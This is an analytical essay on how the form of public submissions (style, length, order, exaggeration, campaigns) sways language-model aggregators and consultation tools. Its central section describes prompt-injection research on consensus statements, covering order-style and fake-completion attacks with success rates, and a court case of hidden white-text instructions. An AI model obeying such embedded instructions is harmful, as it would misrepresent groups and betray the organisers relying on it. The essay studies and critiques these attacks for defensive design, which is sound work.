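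There is some evidence that reward models make such mistakes. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on texts in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English. The models were about four percentage points less accurate on the African American Language texts, and they often preferred the mainstream versions. If accuracy fell from 75% to 71%, for example, a person's average contribution would fall from 0.50 to 0.42 of a vote, or by 16%.

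But ordinary reward models predict which answers people in general will like. The Habermas Machine's reward model predicts what one person will like, and dialect appears in that person's paragraph rather than in the candidate statements, so the two models' errors might differ in size. Mire and colleagues tested a form of ranking, but Tessler and colleagues gave only an argument for their concern about aggregation. Measuring the effect would be fairly easy, because the Habermas Machine's participants ranked some of the statements themselves. Researchers could compare the predicted and actual rankings for fluent and less fluent writers, and check whether the errors favoured one group.

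### Style as a sign of care or knowledge

Models might be right to pay some attention to style, because people who know a subject often cite sources and write clearly, and careless writing may reflect careless thinking. Żatuchin's review offers some support for this. One study found that on tasks with checkable answers, strong judges were mostly justified in preferring their own answers, because these were correct. But in another study, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, which suggests that style also had its own effect.

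Laurito's team dealt with this possibility by measuring bias as how far the models' preference exceeded people's. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model which chooses a product for the style of its description is mistakenly treating prose as evidence about the product. The earlier *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) accepts that research papers are different, because an abstract is a sample of how the paper is written. A submission about compulsory voting falls between the two, because its prose may be weak evidence of how much its author knows but not of the effects of fines.

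Human preference is an imperfect standard here because people also respond to style. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of readers preferred abstracts that a model had edited, compared with 27 to 28% for those written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Some readers took grammatical mistakes as a sign of authenticity and others as a sign of poor quality.

Any link between a submission's style and its writer's knowledge is likely to weaken as more people draft with AI. Suppose that 40% of submitters know the subject well, and that 80% of them write polished text, compared with 30% of the rest. A polished submission then has a 64% chance of coming from someone knowledgeable. If half of the people who write rough text start polishing it with a chatbot, that chance falls to 48%, not much above the 40% for submitters in general. An aggregator that still trusted polish as much as before would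 be giving extra weight to submissions because a chatbot had polished them.

Researchers can also try to separate argument from eloquence by controlling the content. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models acting as advocates tried to change the verdicts of models acting as judges. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the judges were less persuadable when the advocates' prompts supplied the arguments from the original case. The paper interprets this as a sign that new arguments, not just fluent ones, had helped to persuade. But the differences were small, and only one was statistically significant. If the comparisons were independent and supplying the arguments made no difference, at least 14 would still go this way about 6% of the time.

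For aggregation, a more direct test would separate polish from care. A researcher could ask submitters factual questions about the subject, then have a model polish the paragraphs of a randomly chosen half without adding or removing reasons. The answers would show whether style in the original paragraphs predicted knowledge after controlling for the quality of the reasons. The added polish would carry no information about the author, so any extra weight the aggregator gave it in the statement would be an effect of form. The researcher could also tell the aggregator that the polishing was random. If the extra weight remained, the aggregator could not be relying on a reasonable inference about who had taken more care.

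## What happens when a submission contains instructions to the model?

Length, tone and polish can at most make an opinion more prominent, but an embedded instruction could change the model's task. If the model follows an instruction to leave out everyone else's views, its output will contain only the submitter's opinion. Researchers have tested how such instructions affect consensus statements, although their experiments lack some important controls.

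### One stream of text

The model receives the task and the submissions as a single text. Labels such as "Participant 3" may mark where each submission begins, but they are also text, and submitters can type them too. The model's training data includes a huge number of requests followed by text that fulfils them. A request inside a submission fits this pattern, so the model may fulfil it too. Developers can train a model to favour the organiser's request, but this makes that outcome more likely without guaranteeing it.

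In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Attackers learned to type SQL commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Engineers solved this by keeping commands and user data apart, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no such separation because they only predict the next token, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely solved. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. An applicant can hide a sentence in a CV asking for approval, and the model may act on it.

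Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" if someone who lacks its authority can trick it into misusing that authority. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. An aggregator has the authority to write in the group's name, so one member could trick it into attributing to the group a view that the other members reject.

Commands are harder to tell from content in aggregation than in recruitment. A recruiter's model can safely ignore every request in a CV, but an aggregator has to take account of what submitters want. "The statement must mention the poor" could be an opinion about fines or an order to the model. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* that a participant could manipulate a model by accident, with wording that happens to work as a prompt.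 Such accidents might be common because political writing is full of imperatives, but their experiments tested only deliberate attacks.

### One overwritten paragraph

Gudiño and colleagues reported results for three models in the January 2026 version of the study, and Gudiño-Rosero extended the test to seven in the October 2026 version, a chapter of his dissertation. Both versions use opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments in the UK.

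In the October version, each of the seven models read a question, such as whether Scotland should become independent, and paragraphs by three to six people, then wrote a consensus statement. Gudiño-Rosero then replaced one paragraph with an attacking text and had the model write another statement. A classifier labelled both statements as for, against or unclear. The test covered 62 questions.

The attacking texts came in versions for and against each policy, and used five rhetorical strategies:

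- direct orders to abandon the task
- orders to say that agreement is impossible
- emotional appeals
- false claims of expert support
- invented statistics

Each text also came in two technical forms. One gives the model a new order. The other first imitates a finished answer, so that the original task seems to be over, and then gives the order. In the dissertation's example of the second form, the order appears as the opinion of an invented extra participant. All the texts were readable to people, and Gudiño-Rosero did not test the strings of apparent gibberish that attackers can generate by automated search.

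The table shows how often the output moved to the side the attack favoured, among the 35,521 pairs whose clean statement matched the group's majority.

| Attack | Stance without the attack | Moved to the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the policy | Unclear | 79.2% |
| Supports the policy | Against | 58% |
| Opposes the policy | Unclear | 49.2% |
| Opposes the policy | For | 35.3% |

All seven models changed their stance more often when the original statement was unclear. Gudiño-Rosero attributes this to the lack of a strong majority in an evenly divided group, which lets a single text change the model's stance. If this is right, summaries are easiest to manipulate on the questions where people most need them to be trustworthy.

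Attacks in favour of a policy were more successful here, but Gudiño and colleagues had found the opposite in 2025, when they tested only Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 Nano. The easier direction may therefore depend on the models or on details of the test. Success also varied with the political side an attack favoured.

### Orders and persuasion

In the January version, the two strategies that consist of orders changed the output's stance in 35% to 52% of pairs, depending on the model and the strategy. Emotional language and invented statistics changed it in 25% to 32%. The October version, which covers more models, shows the same pattern, with false authority also in the lower group.

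Comparing the strategies is sounder than taking any single rate at face value. The researchers applied all five to the same questions, so chance variation and the loss of the original paragraph should affect each about equally. The remaining gap, between 3 and 27 points, presumably comes from the texts themselves.

The persuasive texts also contain commands, though, so this gap doesn't measure the difference between commanding a model and persuading it. The test set for the earlier version had four emotional texts, four that cited false authorities and four with invented statistics. All 12 include instructions about what the consensus statement should contain, and most also include instructions to disregard other views. These are phrased as advice or as the only reasonable conclusion, whereas the direct orders are blunt. If one of these texts changed the output, the instructions alone might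 have caused the change, rather than the emotion or the false evidence.

The October version makes the emotional category even harder to interpret. It lists eight texts under "emotional appeals" that the earlier version listed separately, as warnings of negative consequences. These include suggestions that the model's task is harming democracy or violating people's privacy. Five of the eight contain explicit commands to override the model's instructions.

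The texts claiming that agreement is impossible contain very little argument, although Gudiño and colleagues describe them as "rational-sounding arguments" and conclude that such arguments work better than emotion. The texts order the model to say that the issue is too complex or contentious, usually after telling it to ignore what came before. A more cautious conclusion is that short, blunt orders worked better than long texts with a politely worded order at the end. The blunt ones in the test set have fewer than 30 words, not counting the name of the policy, while those with invented statistics have more than 70. Evidently, an embedded instruction doesn't need padding to work.

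### The balance of opinions

Replacing an opponent's paragraph with a text in favour of a policy could change the outcome even if the model ignored the command, but Gudiño and colleagues mostly avoided this problem. In the 2025 version, texts in favour of a policy replaced only supporters' paragraphs, and texts against it replaced only opponents' paragraphs. The October version describes the attacks similarly but less explicitly.

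Suppose two people in a group of four support Scottish independence and two oppose it. An attack in favour of independence then replaces one supporter's paragraph. If the aggregator treats the attack as an ordinary opinion, the group is still tied. If it ignores the attack, one supporter remains against two opponents, and the statement should lean against independence. Neither case would produce a statement in favour, so the change in the number of people on each side can't easily explain the figures in the table.

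Overwriting an opinion with an attack could inflate the overall misalignment rate, which counts every change of stance. In a group of five with three supporters and two opponents, the majority is in favour. If an attack overwrites one supporter's opinion and the model ignores the attack, the remaining opinions are tied. A model that then writes an unclear statement has resisted the attack and reported the group accurately, but the change in stance still counts as misalignment. When testing defences, Gudiño-Rosero adjusted for this by recalculating the majority without the attacker.

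The same arithmetic applies to submissions that order the model to say agreement is impossible. If the model reads such a submission as a sincere opinion, the group of five has two supporters, two opponents and one person who thinks the question can't be settled. Under the study's majority rule, the correct outcome is then "unclear". Some of this strategy's apparent success may therefore come from models that counted the text as an opinion rather than obeying it.

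### Chance and the missing plain opinion

Neither version seems to include a control submission without the instruction, which would isolate the instruction's effect. The attacking texts are more emphatic than most participants' paragraphs, and some add false evidence. Without the control, it is impossible to tell how much of the 79.2% came from the instruction and how much from replacing a moderate supporter with a zealous one.

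The study also doesn't report how often the stance changes between two runs on identical input. For Llama 3.1 8B without defences, attacks changed the stance in 57.9% of pairs. The same model's clean statements failed to match the majority 63% of the time. If those failures were random and equally likely on every prompt, then whenever a first clean run matched the majority, a second would have differed from it 63% of the time, more often than under attack. If the model always failed on the same prompts, the second run would never have differed. The published figures are compatible with any rate between these extremes. The true rate is probably much lower than 63%, because a model's stance usually depends heavily on the question, but it could still account for a substantial part of the 57.9%.

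A new paragraph of almost any kind might also flip a statement that was nearly undecided, and the results for unclear statements hint at this. About a fifth of the attacks ordered the model to say that no agreement was possible. If the model had followed these orders, the unclear statements they targeted should have stayed unclear, so at most about 80% of unclear statements could have moved to agreement, and 79.2% did. Either almost all the other attacks succeeded, which would be surprising given the lower overall rates, or some orders to declare agreement impossible led to statements in favour of the policy, which would not be obedience. The classifier may also have mislabelled some statements.

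The direction of the changes is better evidence that the attacks had some effect. Among unclear statements, attacks against a policy moved 49.2% to "against", so at most 50.8% can have moved to "for". Attacks in favour moved 79.2% to "for". If the two kinds of attack went into similar groups, reversing the attack's direction changed the share of favourable statements by at least 28 percentage points. Random variation would not consistently match the direction of the attack, so chance alone is a poor explanation for a difference that large. But the difference combines the effect of the command with the effect of an emphatic opinion.

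A researcher could measure obedience more directly with a harmless instruction. One submission might contain an ordinary opinion and a request that the statement include an unusual word, such as the name of a flower. The request wouldn't alter the balance of opinions, and the word would almost never appear by chance, so its appearance would show that the model had followed the instruction. The researcher could then repeat the test with the submission in different places, because an instruction near the end of the prompt is closer to where the model starts writing.

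The attacks also affected only the drafting step of the Habermas Machine's procedure. In the full system, if a statement ignores four people, they can read it and vote against it. Gudiño-Rosero's results apply most directly to the simplest design, in which one model reads everything and its first answer is final.

### From five opinions to forty

A command might matter less when the model reads many more opinions. Gudiño and colleagues tested this with comments from Smartvote, a Swiss website on which candidates for parliament explain their views on policy. They used 26,502 comments on 374 questions, written in German, French or Italian by members of 26 parties. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, combined 5 to 40 comments at a time into a statement for one party. About half of the 48,192 prompts contained attacks in favour of a policy, and the other half contained attacks against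 one.

Attacks still succeeded at a rate above zero when more than 30 people had contributed. The paper presents this as confirmation that a single attack can work in larger groups and in several languages. Without a repeated clean run, though, a rate above zero is weak evidence, because any model whose stance sometimes varies would produce one. Members of one party also probably agree with one another more than the British participants did, which could make the majority's stance harder to overturn.

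How quickly the success rate falls as groups grow matters more than whether it reaches zero. An ordinary opinion is a fifth of the input in a group of five and a fortieth in a group of 40, so its influence should shrink a great deal. An instruction to disregard everyone else could work equally well in both groups, because it applies to the whole task regardless of the number of texts. If ordinary opinions lost influence in larger groups and embedded instructions did not, this would be strong evidence that the model was following the instructions. Embedded instructions would then also be a greater danger in a consultation with 1,000 submissions, where each honest participant has very little influence.

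### Hidden text in papers and court filings

Outside experiments, scientists have already hidden messages in their papers to influence reviews written with AI, according to a 2025 report in *Nature* cited by Gudiño and colleagues. The report shows that some people will try this when a model may affect their careers. It doesn't show how a model would combine such a text with others, because reviewing a paper is a judging task.

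A Connecticut court dealt with a similar attempt in August 2026, which Koebler (2026) reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With*. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, had used tiny white text on the white background of his filings to instruct any AI system reading them to produce output in his favour. A court employee noticed the hidden text because of odd gaps in the documents, according to *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, The Insider's Russian-language account of Koebler's report.

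The hidden text had no effect on the ruling, because the court does not use AI to decide filings and the judge read Elliott's motion on paper before denying it. He still withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, because the attempt was improper whether or not it worked (Mondaq, *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*). He compared it to a private communication with the court that the other side can't see or answer. Bush and Gray (2026) write in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that this appears to be the first US decision to punish such an attack on a court. The judge cited a Brazilian ruling from May 2026 against lawyers who had used white text to target a labour court's AI tool for handling its caseload.

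Elliott called his hidden text an "audit". He reasoned that if the court didn't use AI, nobody would find the text, and if it did, the output would reveal this. A harmless request would have served that purpose, but an instruction to side with him could also have changed the result he was supposedly testing. Elliott did hide some jokes in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a video, but this was after the court had warned him about sanctions, according to The National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*.

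White text could work the same way in a consultation that accepts uploaded documents, because software that extracts the words normally discards their colour. A plain web form doesn't allow formatting, so anybody who opened the submission would see the command. That gives little protection if the organiser passes 1,000 submissions to a model because nobody has time to read them.

### Larger current models

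Most of the seven models in the October test are small. The largest with a stated size, GPT-OSS 20B, has 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The version of Chinchilla in the original Habermas Machine had 70 billion. Gudiño-Rosero chose models that could run on a single graphics processor or were available over the internet, which made tens of thousands of runs affordable. An organiser using a leading commercial system would have a much more capable model, probably with more training against prompt injection.

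There is very little direct evidence on such systems. After the Connecticut ruling, Koebler's publication, 404 Media, gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to rule on it. The Insider reports that ChatGPT decided against the motion. When asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them, but that they were a reason to doubt the good faith of whoever had filed the document.

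This is one informal test of one document, and the motion may have been weak enough to fail anyway. A model's account of what it noticed is also unreliable evidence of what influenced its answer, especially when the question mentions hidden instructions. A better test would give ChatGPT the same motion many times with the white text and many times without it, and compare the decisions. That would still only test how the model judges a motion. When a model aggregates submissions, the command might have a smaller effect, such as making the summary mention the submitter's reasons more prominently.

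The rates for small models may not be an upper limit. A more capable model may be better at recognising that a request comes from a submitter, but it may also be better at carrying out requests, including complicated or subtly worded ones that a small model would misunderstand.

ChatGPT's reply also raises the possibility that an embedded instruction could count against the participant who wrote it. Suppose a participant gives two good reasons to oppose compulsory voting and adds an order to the model. An aggregator might follow the order, ignore it and keep the reasons, or leave out the whole paragraph because it contains the order. In the last case the instruction would still have a form effect, but the opposite of the one the participant intended. Counting how often the statement moves to the participant's side would miss this, so a test on larger models should also record whether the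 participant's reasons appear in the statement.

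## How much could a submitter gain in a real process, and would human readers do better?

Governments already use language models on public consultations, mostly to classify submissions and count themes rather than to write a consensus statement. How much a submitter could gain from the form of a submission depends heavily on which of these tasks the model does.

### New Zealand's 22,821 submissions

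In November 2024, New Zealand's government asked the public about a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, which would set out principles for good regulation and create a board to assess existing rules against them. According to the Ministry for Regulation's *Summary of Submissions* (2025), a language model classified the stance of all 22,821 submissions. It labelled 20,108 as opposed (88%), 76 as wholly or partly in favour (0.33%) and 2,637 as unclear.

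The ministry wrote the rules for this classification, and a consultancy, Public Voice, ran the model. Ministry staff classified a sample by hand, and the two organisations refined the model until its results closely matched the staff's.

Staff, not the model, summarised people's reasons. They read 939 submissions from organisations, from Māori tribes and subtribes, and from individuals who had written more than 10,000 characters (roughly 1,700 words). Another 605 submissions met the same criteria but reused somebody else's text, so staff grouped them and left them out of the published counts of reasons.

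This selection strongly favoured long submissions. The sample included only 482 of the 22,340 submissions from individuals, about 2%, and these were on average about 12 times as long as the rest. In a June 2025 reply to an information request, the Ministry for Regulation said it expected these submissions to contain more detailed feedback. Staff also read every email while sorting the inbox, as well as hundreds of other detailed submissions, so the shorter texts were read too. Still, the clearest advantage for long submissions in this process came from a rule that officials wrote, not from the model.

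The Ministry for Regulation's *Official information request* (2025), a reply dated 10 July, contains the model's prompts. To count as support, a submission had to endorse or strongly praise the Bill as a whole, and the prompt gave "strongly support" as a typical phrase. The criteria for opposition were broader and included agreement with the submissions of two named critics or a public-sector union. The model was told to choose "unclear" if it was uncertain. One rule assigned "unclear" to people who disagreed with parts of the Bill without explicitly opposing all of it, but another counted rejection of a core component as opposition. Submitters could have had their opposition recorded more reliably by writing "I oppose this Bill".

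Neither the prompts nor the summary's account of the method mentions the order of the submissions or whether several shared a prompt. If the model received them one at a time, position could not matter, and an embedded instruction could falsify only one of the 22,821 entries. If it received them in batches, the instruction could also have affected the submissions next to it. Either way, the overall result would have been the same, because opponents would still have outnumbered supporters by more than seven to one if every unclear submission had counted as support.

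When the Bill reached a parliamentary committee, the ministry again chose some submissions for closer analysis. According to Riddell's request for the submitters' names, *Submitters ro Regulatory Standards Bill*, it chose 1,317 for their detail or unique arguments, a criterion that rewards padding less.

### Themes, samples and full readings

The UK government's tool Consult finds common themes in the answers to each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every answer. In its first live trial, for the Scottish Government, staff also read all 2,000 responses, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025).

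The Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) works similarly, but it uses several model runs to propose the themes and a majority vote to assign them to responses. Staff read a random sample of responses to make sure the list of themes is complete. Checking which themes the models assigned to each response is optional, according to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). The tool had processed 200,000 responses by then. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* lists the national transport strategy and the rules for booking driving tests among its uses.

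Other organisers have still had people read every submission. In Nelson, New Zealand, the city council had a model count views for and against its long-term plan and summarise them for a first draft of its report. Staff and elected members also read all 1,505 submissions (RNZ, *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions*, 2025). Australian officials did the same in a consultation on high-risk AI, according to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026).

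In all these cases, people can correct the model's output before it influences a decision. A reader who sees the full text will probably notice an instruction addressed to the model. Small effects of tone or length are harder to catch, because the reader would need to know what the model would have done with a plainer version.

### Control, knowledge and a close contest

To gain from the length, style or position of a submission, a submitter has to control that feature, know which way it works and be in a process where the result is close enough for it to matter. Length and tone are easy to control. It is harder to find out which way they work, and in New Zealand the ministry released its prompts six months after submissions closed. But Consult's code is open source, so a determined submitter could test drafts on it beforehand. Without the other submissions, these tests would be a poor guide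 to a summary written from a single prompt, but a much better guide to a system that classifies each text separately.

The importance of a close contest is easy to underestimate. Suppose an organiser has 100 groups, of which 20 are evenly split and 80 have a clear majority. In the split groups, polishing one submission raises the chance that the statement takes its author's side from 50% to 65%. In the other 80 it changes nothing. The average gain is

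0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 percentage points.

Submitters who know that their group is split can expect to gain 15 points, while those who know nothing about their group can expect 3. Submitters may also misjudge which style the model prefers, since some judges reward length and others brevity. If those who know nothing about their group have a 70% chance of guessing the style correctly, and a wrong guess loses as many points as a right one gains, their expected gain falls to 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2 points. That is hardly worth an evening's work for one person, but it might be for a lobbyist who takes part in hundreds of consultations.

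The real distribution of effects is probably less neat, but Gudiño-Rosero's attacks also succeeded more often when the original statement was unclear. An experiment on aggregation should therefore report results separately for close and lopsided groups, because an average effect of 3 points could come from a small effect everywhere or a serious one on the most disputed questions.

Official reports can have thresholds too. The Department for Transport encourages its analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage, because people who answer consultations are not a representative sample. If the form of submissions moved a theme from 47% to 49% of responses, such a report might not change, but a shift of the same size could matter if it changed which theme came first.

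A submitter's reason can be mentioned even when opinion is lopsided. The executive summary of the New Zealand consultation lists six common reasons for opposing the Bill and six for supporting it, although opponents outnumbered supporters by more than 260 to one. A supporter with a well-explained reason therefore had a far better chance of seeing it in the summary than an opponent did. When organisers try to report the full range of views, as they often should, people with unusual arguments that are clear enough to quote gain the most, so in a lopsided consultation a distinct reason would help a submitter more than a forceful one.

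### Exaggeration

Submitters can also change their substance by claiming a more extreme view than they hold. Suppose three people propose a fine for not voting, and their honest answers are $20, $40 and $60. The mean is $40. If the third person reports $120 instead, the mean becomes

(20 + 40 + 120) / 3 = $60,

which is exactly what that person wanted. The median, the middle answer, remains $40 whether the third person reports $60, $120 or a million.

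Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, call a rule for combining judgments manipulable if someone can move the group's answer towards their own sincere answer by misreporting their judgments. They prove that a rule which accepts every consistent set of judgments can be immune to manipulation only if it meets two conditions. The group's answer on each issue must depend only on people's answers to that issue, and it must not change when another person comes to agree with it. The mean fails the second condition. If half the group says 10 and half says 20, the mean is 15, but it rises when someone switches from 10 to 15.

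The median meets both conditions, but it can produce inconsistent answers when issues are linked. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate a country's number of workers, its output per worker and its total output. The median number of workers multiplied by the median output per worker is €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. More generally, a further theorem shows that for sufficiently connected issues, no rule can be immune to manipulation while also accepting all consistent judgments, giving consistent answers, treating people equally and being neutral between any two sets of judgments that divide the group.

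This result applies to a language model only loosely. Dietrich and List define manipulation for answers that can be ordered from low to high, such as sums of money. Stances can sometimes be ordered this way, but arguments such as "fines hurt the poor", "forced voters guess" and "courts would clog" have no obvious order. The theorem also assumes that rearranging judgments among people doesn't change the result. An aggregator with a position effect violates this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but that doesn't make it any harder to manipulate.

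A more basic difference is that a model receives the whole text, while a rule in Dietrich and List's framework receives only judgments, so a submitter has to misreport a judgment to manipulate it. Someone who adds a false credential or polishes the prose might gain influence over a model while stating their opinion about the fine honestly.

The difference between the mean and the median still helps in choosing a design. A summary that conveys how strongly a group feels may behave somewhat like a mean, so one person who calls the fine "an outrage" could push the text from "some concern" to "serious concern". A count of stances behaves more like a median. With two options, the median is the majority's choice, and a furious opponent counts the same as a mild one. An organiser could also have a model extract each proposed fine and use ordinary software to calculate the median. If emphatic wording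 led the model to record $120 for the third person instead of $60, the median would still be $40. But this protection would fail if an instruction embedded in a submission changed other people's records.

### Campaigns and AI-drafted submissions

An organised campaign can gain much more than a well-written paragraph can. If 1,000 people are evenly divided and someone adds 100 fabricated submissions for one side, that side's share rises from 50% to 54.5%, even if the aggregator counts every text correctly. This gain comes from inflating the apparent number of people who hold a view, not from the form of the submissions. Form still matters, because varied wording makes the fabrication harder to detect.

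Campaigns also include sincere people who borrow words, and treating shared wording as proof of fabrication would exclude them. In a reply dated 2 July 2025, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation printed some of the templates it had found, from sources such as a party's website, a newsletter and a Facebook post. One was a list of 100 sentences against the Bill based on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. There are about 75 million ways to pick five of them, so two people using the same list will rarely send the same text. The person who made the request said that the responsible minister, David Seymour, had claimed bots created 99.5% of the submissions. The ministry replied that it held no information to support this.

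The ministry dealt with sincere copying reasonably well. It removed duplicates from the same person and counted the stance of each remaining submission. When it analysed reasons, it grouped long submissions that reused the same text. A model that reads everything in one prompt may handle copying less well. If 300 people send versions of one template, the model might correctly report that 300 people share a concern, but its summary might also rely too heavily on the template's wording, which would be unfair to everyone else.

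Language models make it easy to word each copy of a submission differently. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes 20,000 emails that reached an air-quality agency in Southern California before its board voted 7–5 against a rule to phase out gas appliances. The agency found the emails suspicious and contacted about 175 of the apparent senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many emails were fake, and the agency did not establish that AI had written the emails. But the vote would have been reversed if two board members had changed sides, so a submitter had good reason to try to influence it. The emails were aimed at a board of people, who can be exposed to manufactured opinion even when no language model processes the submissions.

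The same article mentions a British service that helps people object to housing projects and automatically sends their comments to every project under review. This makes it easier for people who struggle to write a formal objection to take part. It also lets one motivated person object to projects they would otherwise never have heard of. AI can reduce the effort of commenting to almost nothing. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, argues that officials used to be able to tell from that effort how much an issue mattered to people.

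The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* warns that if an organiser uses AI to analyse a consultation full of AI-written responses, the picture of public opinion could be "doubly distorted". The institute sells training on consultations, and it cites no case in which this happened. The effect is still plausible, because models used as judges seem to favour model-written prose, even when they come from different companies. A campaign that submitted AI-written responses could then benefit from both their number and their style.

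### Once everyone adapts

Some of these advantages disappear when everyone pursues them. If all submitters pad or polish their submissions, none stands out, and they have spent time or money for no gain. If most but not all do, those who can't or won't are at a disadvantage.

Exaggeration follows a similar pattern. Suppose the three people proposing a fine must choose a figure between $0 and $100. If only the third exaggerates, by reporting $100, the mean rises to about $53. The first person may respond with $0 and the second with $20. The mean then returns to $40, and none of them can move it closer to their own view by changing their answer. But the organiser would wrongly conclude that the group ranges from people who want no fine to people who want a very large one. This is a serious problem if the purpose is to find reasons and compromises rather than a number.

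Organisers also adapt. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Planning Magazine that more AI comments would make all comments less credible, and that new checks would discourage real people from taking part. He called this "a race to the bottom". If he is right, a submitter's gain may be brief, and officials could go on distrusting comments after it ends.

### Order and length with human readers

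People are also sensitive to order. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used California's practice of ordering ballot names by a randomly drawn alphabet to measure the advantage of being listed first. Major-party candidates gained roughly one to three percentage points in primaries, but order had no clear effect on them in general elections, where voters can rely on party labels. Choosing among unfamiliar names is very different from reading arguments, so these figures can't be applied to officials reading submissions. They do suggest that order matters more when people have little other information.

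Length can strongly predict human grades. In 2005, Les Perelman, who ran a writing programme at MIT, looked at sample essays from the SAT, a US university entrance test. He told *The New York Times* that someone who graded them by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time. This doesn't prove that graders rewarded padding, because students who had more to say or wrote more fluently would also have filled more of the page in the 25 minutes allowed.

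The best data on how officials read consultations measure agreement about themes. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested Consult, a tool that assigns themes to answers, on a UK consultation about disability benefits. Two reviewers checked the same 17,000 answers and ended up with identical themes for 65% of them. In a second phase, one reviewer checked each of 70,738 answers and left Consult's themes unchanged for 73%. The Incubator, which built Consult, concludes that the tool agreed with reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other.

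That comparison favours the tool. Reviewers saw its suggestions before making their own choices, and the median check took 19 seconds, so some of the agreement may be deference. Experts also gave feedback on the themes between the two phases. The evaluation measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted. A score of 1 is perfect agreement. On answers from an organised campaign, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against the two reviewers in the first phase, slightly below their agreement with each other (0.48), but 0.86 in the second. Clearer themes or less critical reviewers could explain much of the increase.

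The Department for Transport's blind test avoids this problem, because people assigned the themes without seeing CAT's choices. CAT scored 0.75 in that test, compared with 0.93 when staff corrected its output. The two tests used different questions, so staff deferring to CAT may explain only part of the gap. Where the department could compare people with each other, CAT generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed among themselves.

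Agreement between officials and models doesn't rule out form effects, however, because both could overlook reasons in hesitant answers and so make the same mistake. Only the kind of paired test used on models could show whether officials respond to form.

Human reading is also limited by time. PublicTechnology reports that about 500 UK government consultations a year take about 75,000 days of analysis, or 150 days each. For large consultations, people sometimes analyse only a sample. If one person in 10,000 makes an important point, a random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including it. A model that processes every response could pick up that point, provided it doesn't discard rare ones. But Eddie Clark, a law lecturer quoted by RNZ, says New Zealand officials handled more than 100,000 submissions on a 2021 bill before AI was widely available, and that the real problem is a lack of time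 and money.

### Scattered errors and repeated ones

Even if officials and a model made equally large errors, the pattern of those errors would matter. Suppose 20 officials each read 50 of 1,000 submissions. Some favour formal writing and others distrust it, and their individual preferences have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If those preferences are independent, the standard deviation of their average is

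10 / √20 ≈ 2.2 points.

A single model with a 10-point preference for formal writing would apply it to all 1,000 submissions, and adding more submissions would not reduce the bias.

Officials are not fully independent of each other. They may have similar educations and receive the same training, so they will share some preferences, perhaps for standard English, and these won't average out. A single official may also write the final report. Scattered errors cancel only in the total, so if a tired official misreads someone's submission, that person gains nothing from a colleague's opposite mistake on another.

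An error that a model repeats is much easier to exploit than errors that vary from reader to reader. A submitter doesn't know which official will read their text or what that official likes, but can test drafts on a commercial model in private. If several departments use the same model, the same trick could work in all of them, and people whose style the model undervalues would lose out each time. An instruction embedded in a submission is the extreme case, since it might work on every copy of a model but would only puzzle a human reader.

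Repeating the analysis with several models helps only if their mistakes differ. If three models each misclassify 10% of submissions, a majority vote is wrong in 2.8% of cases when their errors are independent, but still in 10% when they all make the same mistakes. The Department for Transport found that majority voting improved CAT's performance, so some of its errors must have differed between runs. But Computer Weekly reports that the tool uses Google's Gemini models, and models from one family may well share preferences about style.

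A model's bias is consistent, so submitters can exploit it, but organisers can also measure it more easily. An organiser can run the same altered submissions through a model thousands of times and estimate its bias fairly precisely. This is harder with officials, who would tire, remember earlier versions and realise that somebody was testing them.

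## Is influence through form always unfair?

An organiser who has measured how the form of submissions affects the result still has to decide whether that effect is a fault. Hardly anyone would defend an aggregator that favours whichever submission it reads first, but many people would defend one that responds to a well-told story. Social choice theory, which studies rules for combining votes and judgments, explains what is wrong with favouring the first submission. Whether a well-told story should have more influence is disputed in moral and democratic theory.

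### Anonymity

A voting rule is anonymous if swapping who cast which ballot never changes the result. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that meets this condition and three others. An aggregator's output varies by chance, so for an aggregator the condition has to concern probabilities. For every output y and every two submissions a and b,

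P(y | …, a, …, b, …) = P(y | …, b, …, a, …).

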